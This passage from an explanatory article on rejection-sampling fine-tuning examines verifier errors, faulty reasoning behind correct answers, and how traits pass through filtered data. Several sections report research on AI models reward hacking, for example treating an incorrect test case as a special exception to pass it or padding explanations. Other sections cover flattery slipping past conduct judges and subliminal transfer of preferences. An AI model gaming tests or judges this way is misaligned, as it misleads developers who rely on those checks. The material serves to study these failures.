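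However, RFT does not always take much less GPU time to train than GRPO. In Chaudhry's experiment, the three RFT runs on each prompt set took a total of 6 to 21 GPU-hours, excluding sample generation, while the three GRPO runs took 16 to 27 GPU-hours, including it. RFT took longest on the easy prompts because the filter kept most of the responses and, in the chosen setting, the model trained on them eight times.

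### Merging the skills of several models

Filtered responses can come from more than one model, so RFT can also combine separate skills. The OneRec Team at Kuaishou, a video platform, used it this way in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026). Their model reasons about a user's history and recommends videos, products, advertisements or live streams. Using GRPO to train one model on all four domains gave weaker results than training a specialist for each, apparently because the domains called for conflicting changes to the model.

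The team therefore trained four specialists with GRPO and used them to write reasoning and recommendations for users whose later choices were known. It kept only responses that recommended an item the user had actually chosen, removed those with poor reasoning, and used the pooled rest to fine-tune the model that had been trained on all four domains.

They also tried on-policy distillation, in which the combined model writes responses and the relevant specialist scores every token. Training raises the probability of tokens to which the specialist assigns a higher probability than the combined model does, and lowers the probability of the others. The table gives recall when the model reasons before recommending. Recall is the percentage of a user's chosen items that appear among the model's top 64 recommendations.

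| Domain | GRPO on all domains | Specialist | RFT | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Product | 3.79 | 3.87 | 4.19 | 4.11 |
| Advertisement | 5.86 | 7.39 | 7.50 | 7.19 |
| Live stream | 16.03 | 18.62 | 18.35 | 18.89 |

A single model trained with RFT beat the specialists in three domains and came close in the fourth. Its advantage over the model trained with GRPO on all domains was much smaller for the top recommendation, at most 0.07 points, so RFT mainly helped the model find a wider range of suitable items. Some of the gain may come from additional training, because RFT started from that GRPO model.

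RFT might cover more items than distillation because the two have different training objectives. The RFT loss is high whenever the model gives a low probability to any kept response, so training pushes the model to cover all of them. In distillation, the specialist scores only what the combined model writes. If the combined model never writes a good recommendation that a specialist would make, it gets no direct training signal for that recommendation.

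Both 2026 reports cover specialised models, so they are weak evidence about how developers train general-purpose ones. They do show that RFT can be useful even when it doesn't outperform reinforcement learning. Any language model can train on another model's filtered responses, whereas a trained model's parameters are hard to transfer to a model of a different size or combine with those of an unrelated model.

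## What faults does the filter let through?

RFT trains the model on every token of an accepted response, including parts the verifier never checks. In the pens example, a response might correctly calculate 8 euros but add a false remark about the price of one pen. The verifier compares only the final number, so the false remark gets the same training weight as the calculation. Verifiers also accept some wrong answers. Even responses with no visible fault can pass an unwanted tendency on to the model trained on them.

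Filtering makes a fault more common if responses that contain it pass more often than average. Suppose 10 percent of responses contain a fault, and half of those pass, compared with a quarter of all responses. The fault then appears in 20 percent of the training data. If responses with the fault passed at the average rate, its share would stay at 10 percent.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

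Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 0.1, and the verifier accepts every correct response but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts the 100 correct responses and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 31 percent of the kept responses are wrong. In general, if $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, the share of kept responses that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon}.$$

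The share falls quickly as the pass rate rises:

| Pass rate | Wrong responses among those kept, with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.25 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% |

Drawing more samples for one prompt does not, on average, change the share of accepted responses that are faulty. But a larger sample count brings in more prompts that the model rarely solves, and their few accepted responses are the least reliable. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected response, then asked human experts to re-examine accepted ones. The experts judged 28 percent of them faulty when two attempts were enough, 35 percent at three or four attempts, and 49 percent at five to eight. Two language models did the same check and found far fewer faults, with shares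 of 24.4 and 12.6 percent in the hardest group.

Rao and colleagues trained with iterative DPO. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of samples per prompt from 2 to 16 tripled the number of training pairs but lowered average accuracy from 21.7 to 20.7 percent. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses, though it is small and DPO also trains on rejected responses.

Giving hard prompts more weight also gives more weight to wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Suppose a model answers one prompt correctly 10 percent of the time and another 90 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts all correct responses and 5 percent of wrong ones. If developers sample both prompts equally often and weight every accepted response equally, 4.8 percent of the training weight goes to wrong responses. If they instead give each prompt the same total weight, the share rises to 15.8 percent.

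Further rounds help only if the verifier's errors are random. In the opening example, an exact round raises the pass rate from 0.10 to 0.69, so 31 percent of responses are still wrong. If the verifier errs independently on each response, it accepts 5 percent of these in the next round, and wrong responses fall to 2.2 percent of the kept data. If it always accepts the same wrong responses, they remain at 31 percent, as with the flawed response in the earlier variation on the pens example.

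### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A verifier that judges every final answer correctly can still accept bad reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happens after expert iteration. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For each version they tested, human annotators read the model's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly and marked the first step with a major mistake, if any.

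The basic filter took 96 sampled solutions per problem and kept those with a correct final answer. Two stricter versions used reward models to choose among 96 candidates. An outcome reward model, trained on whether the final answer was right, picked the best complete solution. A step reward model, trained on human judgements of individual steps, picked the best next step, and the solution continued from there.

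The models also generated 96 solutions per problem at test time, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Starting point | Selection in training | Selection at test time | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Final answer | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Five examples in the prompt | Final answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
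| Five examples in the prompt | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human solutions | Final answer | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Human solutions | Final answer | Outcome reward model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

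Much of the improvement comes from selection at test time, so the fairest comparisons keep that selection the same. For models that started from five examples, stricter selection in training cut faulty reasoning from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. For models that had first learned from human solutions, it made almost no difference (3.7 and 3.4 percent). A stricter filter therefore seems most useful when the model has seen little sound reasoning to imitate.

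These rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4 percent figure would be 2.1 percent if a mistake counted only when both annotators marked it, and 22.8 percent if one annotator's mark was enough. Under the same two rules, the 5.5 percent figure would be 2.6 and 8.4 percent.

The outcome reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions matched the human step labels better than the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K. For the models that started from five examples, they also discarded data from earlier rounds because those solutions contained many reasoning errors. Keeping old data helps preserve variety, but it would also have kept these errors.

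*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identifies six types of faulty reasoning behind correct answers from a Qwen3-4B model. In one, the "Miracle Step", the response reaches a crucial result or the final answer with no intelligible derivation.

Developers can test for such gaps without human readers. When both first attempts at a problem fail, Rao and colleagues show the model its failed attempt and the correct answer and ask for a corrected solution. They then delete the final answer from that solution and have the model finish it from the reasoning alone, discarding the solution if the model doesn't reach the correct answer. The check catches solutions that reach the answer only because the model was shown it, which is also a risk with STaR's hints. It can still miss a false step that doesn't affect the result.

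*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses a language model to judge reasoning but does not report how many faults this judge removes. The human check by Rao and colleagues suggests that such judges can miss more than half of the faults.

### A tendency that survives correct labels

Even if the filter removes every bad response, training on the rest can make the bad behaviour more common. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed this with short programming problems. Each problem came with visible test cases, one of which was incorrect. A program could pass them all only by treating the incorrect case as an exception, which they counted as a hack. The experiment went as follows:

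1. They sampled programs from GPT-4o-mini under a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. It produced hacks 28 percent of the time.
2. They drew ten responses per problem and used a language model to remove hacks. Reading through many of the remaining responses, they found two or three hacks that the judge had missed and removed them too. This left 146 honest solutions.
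3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, with the encouraging instruction deleted from the prompt.
4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. Hacking became less common in the control run, which used the same honest solutions but left the instruction encouraging hacking in the prompt.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning that precedes the code. Half of the accepted responses mentioned the test cases, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent pointed out that one was incorrect. One response discussed writing a workaround for the incorrect case before giving the correct program. Training on such responses with the instruction removed teaches the model to reason about the tests unprompted, which may lead to a hack on a new problem.

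To test whether the effect depended on a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini, they trained other OpenAI models on its responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both of which had hacked often before training. But every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it. A signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up would not have this effect in other models, so the readable reasoning probably matters. They did not test this by training on the programs with the reasoning removed.

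Ordinary RFT trains on the same prompt it sampled from, as the control run did, so the result applies mainly to methods that change the prompt between sampling and training. The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. A commenter on the post also objected that the filter removed hacks from the training data, but nothing removed them at test time.

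### Traits in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no readable connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats part of the experiment. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves a particular animal, such as owls. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes every response that contains anything other than numbers. A student that starts as a copy of the same model trains on 10,000 of these lists and then answers questions about its favourite animal. A control student trains on lists from a model without the owl prompt.

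The reproduction confirmed the effect but found large differences between traits and models. The effect was strongest for politicians. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite in about 0.06 percent of responses after training on control lists, and in about 78 percent after training on lists from a teacher told to love him. When the target was elephants, dogs or tigers, training made the same model less likely to name it. Gemma3-4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. Chess moves also carried traits, but less strongly than numbers.

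A stricter content filter would probably not help. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell lists by a panda-loving teacher from control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two explanations for subliminal learning, which may be compatible. The first is that the effect depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removes most of the effect. The second is based on the finding that a system prompt works much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. When the student is trained on the teacher's numbers, it learns a similar vector, which also changes its answers about animals.

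The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it was weak when LoRA added very few or very many parameters, and vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. With one LoRA setting, Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in 12.9 percent when there was no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 percent.

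Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether teacher and student must be related for transfer to occur. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that number lists did not transfer preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base models that differed in initial weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. The two papers used different kinds of training signal, which may explain the conflict.

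Repeated rounds weaken a trait without necessarily removing it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a love of owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each generation started as a fresh copy of the original model and was trained only on numbers generated by the previous one. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the next generation and was 21.1 percent in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. These averages come from three chains, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the starting teachers because more of their output passed the filter, so other teachers could give different rates.

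A model that trains on its own samples under an unchanged prompt has no new trait to pick up through subliminal learning, because it is its own teacher. This is a greater concern when the filtered responses come from another model, or from the same model under different instructions.

### Filtering for conduct

Developers also filter responses for good conduct, using a language model that compares each response with written rules. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in 2024, does this in its supervised stage, which comes before reinforcement learning. The model receives a request with the relevant safety rules and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the result, and OpenAI keeps the high-scoring responses. It then fine-tunes the model on these responses with the rules removed from the prompts, so that the model learns to apply the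 rules from memory.

Deleting the rules before training is used here to instil good behaviour, although the same technique increased hacking in the coding experiment. Azarbal and colleagues later also used it to encourage good behaviour, by sampling responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and training on them under more permissive prompts.

A conduct filter lets through the violations its judge misses. Suppose 80 percent of a model's responses follow the rules, 18 percent break them in ways the judge detects, and 2 percent break them in ways it misses. Filtering removes the detected violations, so the missed ones rise from 2 percent of all responses to 2.4 percent of those that remain.

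Selecting the highest-scoring response is riskier if the judge overrates responses with a hidden violation, such as flattery that reads as helpfulness. If the judge always ranks these responses first, the filter keeps one whenever any appear among the samples for a prompt. A violation found in 2 percent of responses would then appear in 28 percent of the training data with 16 samples per prompt, and in 73 percent with 64.

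Real reward models are less extreme, but selection can exploit them too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that choosing the best of more samples sometimes raised the true reward before lowering it, and sometimes lowered it from the start. The problem was worse when the reward model was trained on noisy labels.

### Is reinforcement learning more exposed?

Reinforcement learning depends on the same imperfect verifiers. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about charts while rewarding it only for correct formatting. The reward rose to 4.7 times its initial value, but accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial value.

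In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model learned to explain decisions by citing the features responsible. With an exact check, 150 steps of policy-gradient training raised the score on new cases from 0.73 to 0.87. A weaker check tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Training with that check produced explanations that cited eight features where three were enough, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. An RFT filter with the same weak check would also accept these padded explanations.

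RFT's small number of rounds could limit how far such an exploit spreads. Suppose 1 percent of responses use an exploit that always passes, while honest attempts pass a quarter of the time and do not improve. By Brun and Sun's formula, each exact round multiplies the odds of the exploit by four. Its share rises to 4 percent after one round, 14 percent after two, 39 percent after three and 91 percent after five. A developer who stops after one or two rounds avoids most of this growth but also loses any honest improvement from later rounds.

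RFT also gives developers a chance to read the training data before the model learns from it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that developers cannot tell from the records of a reinforcement learning run which accepted responses are exploits, because the records contain no information about correctness beyond the verifier's labels. The same is true of RFT's records, so developers need outside information to detect exploits, such as a human's judgments of a sample of the accepted responses. Reviewing a sample is easier with a fixed dataset than with responses that a training run generates and immediately trains on.

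The experimental evidence that filtering is safer than reinforcement learning is indirect. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a 175-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a web browser, then compared using a reward model to select the best of 64 answers with using it for reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the selected answers to the original model's single answers 68 percent of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the original's only 58 percent of the time. Nakano and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning exploited the reward model's errors more, partly because the reward model had been trained mainly on the kinds of answers that selection produces. But selection also used far more computation per answer, and no model was trained on the selected answers.

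These experiments do not establish that RFT's few rounds make it safer than reinforcement learning. None of them trains the same model with both methods against the same flawed verifier and compares the share of exploits at equal accuracy.
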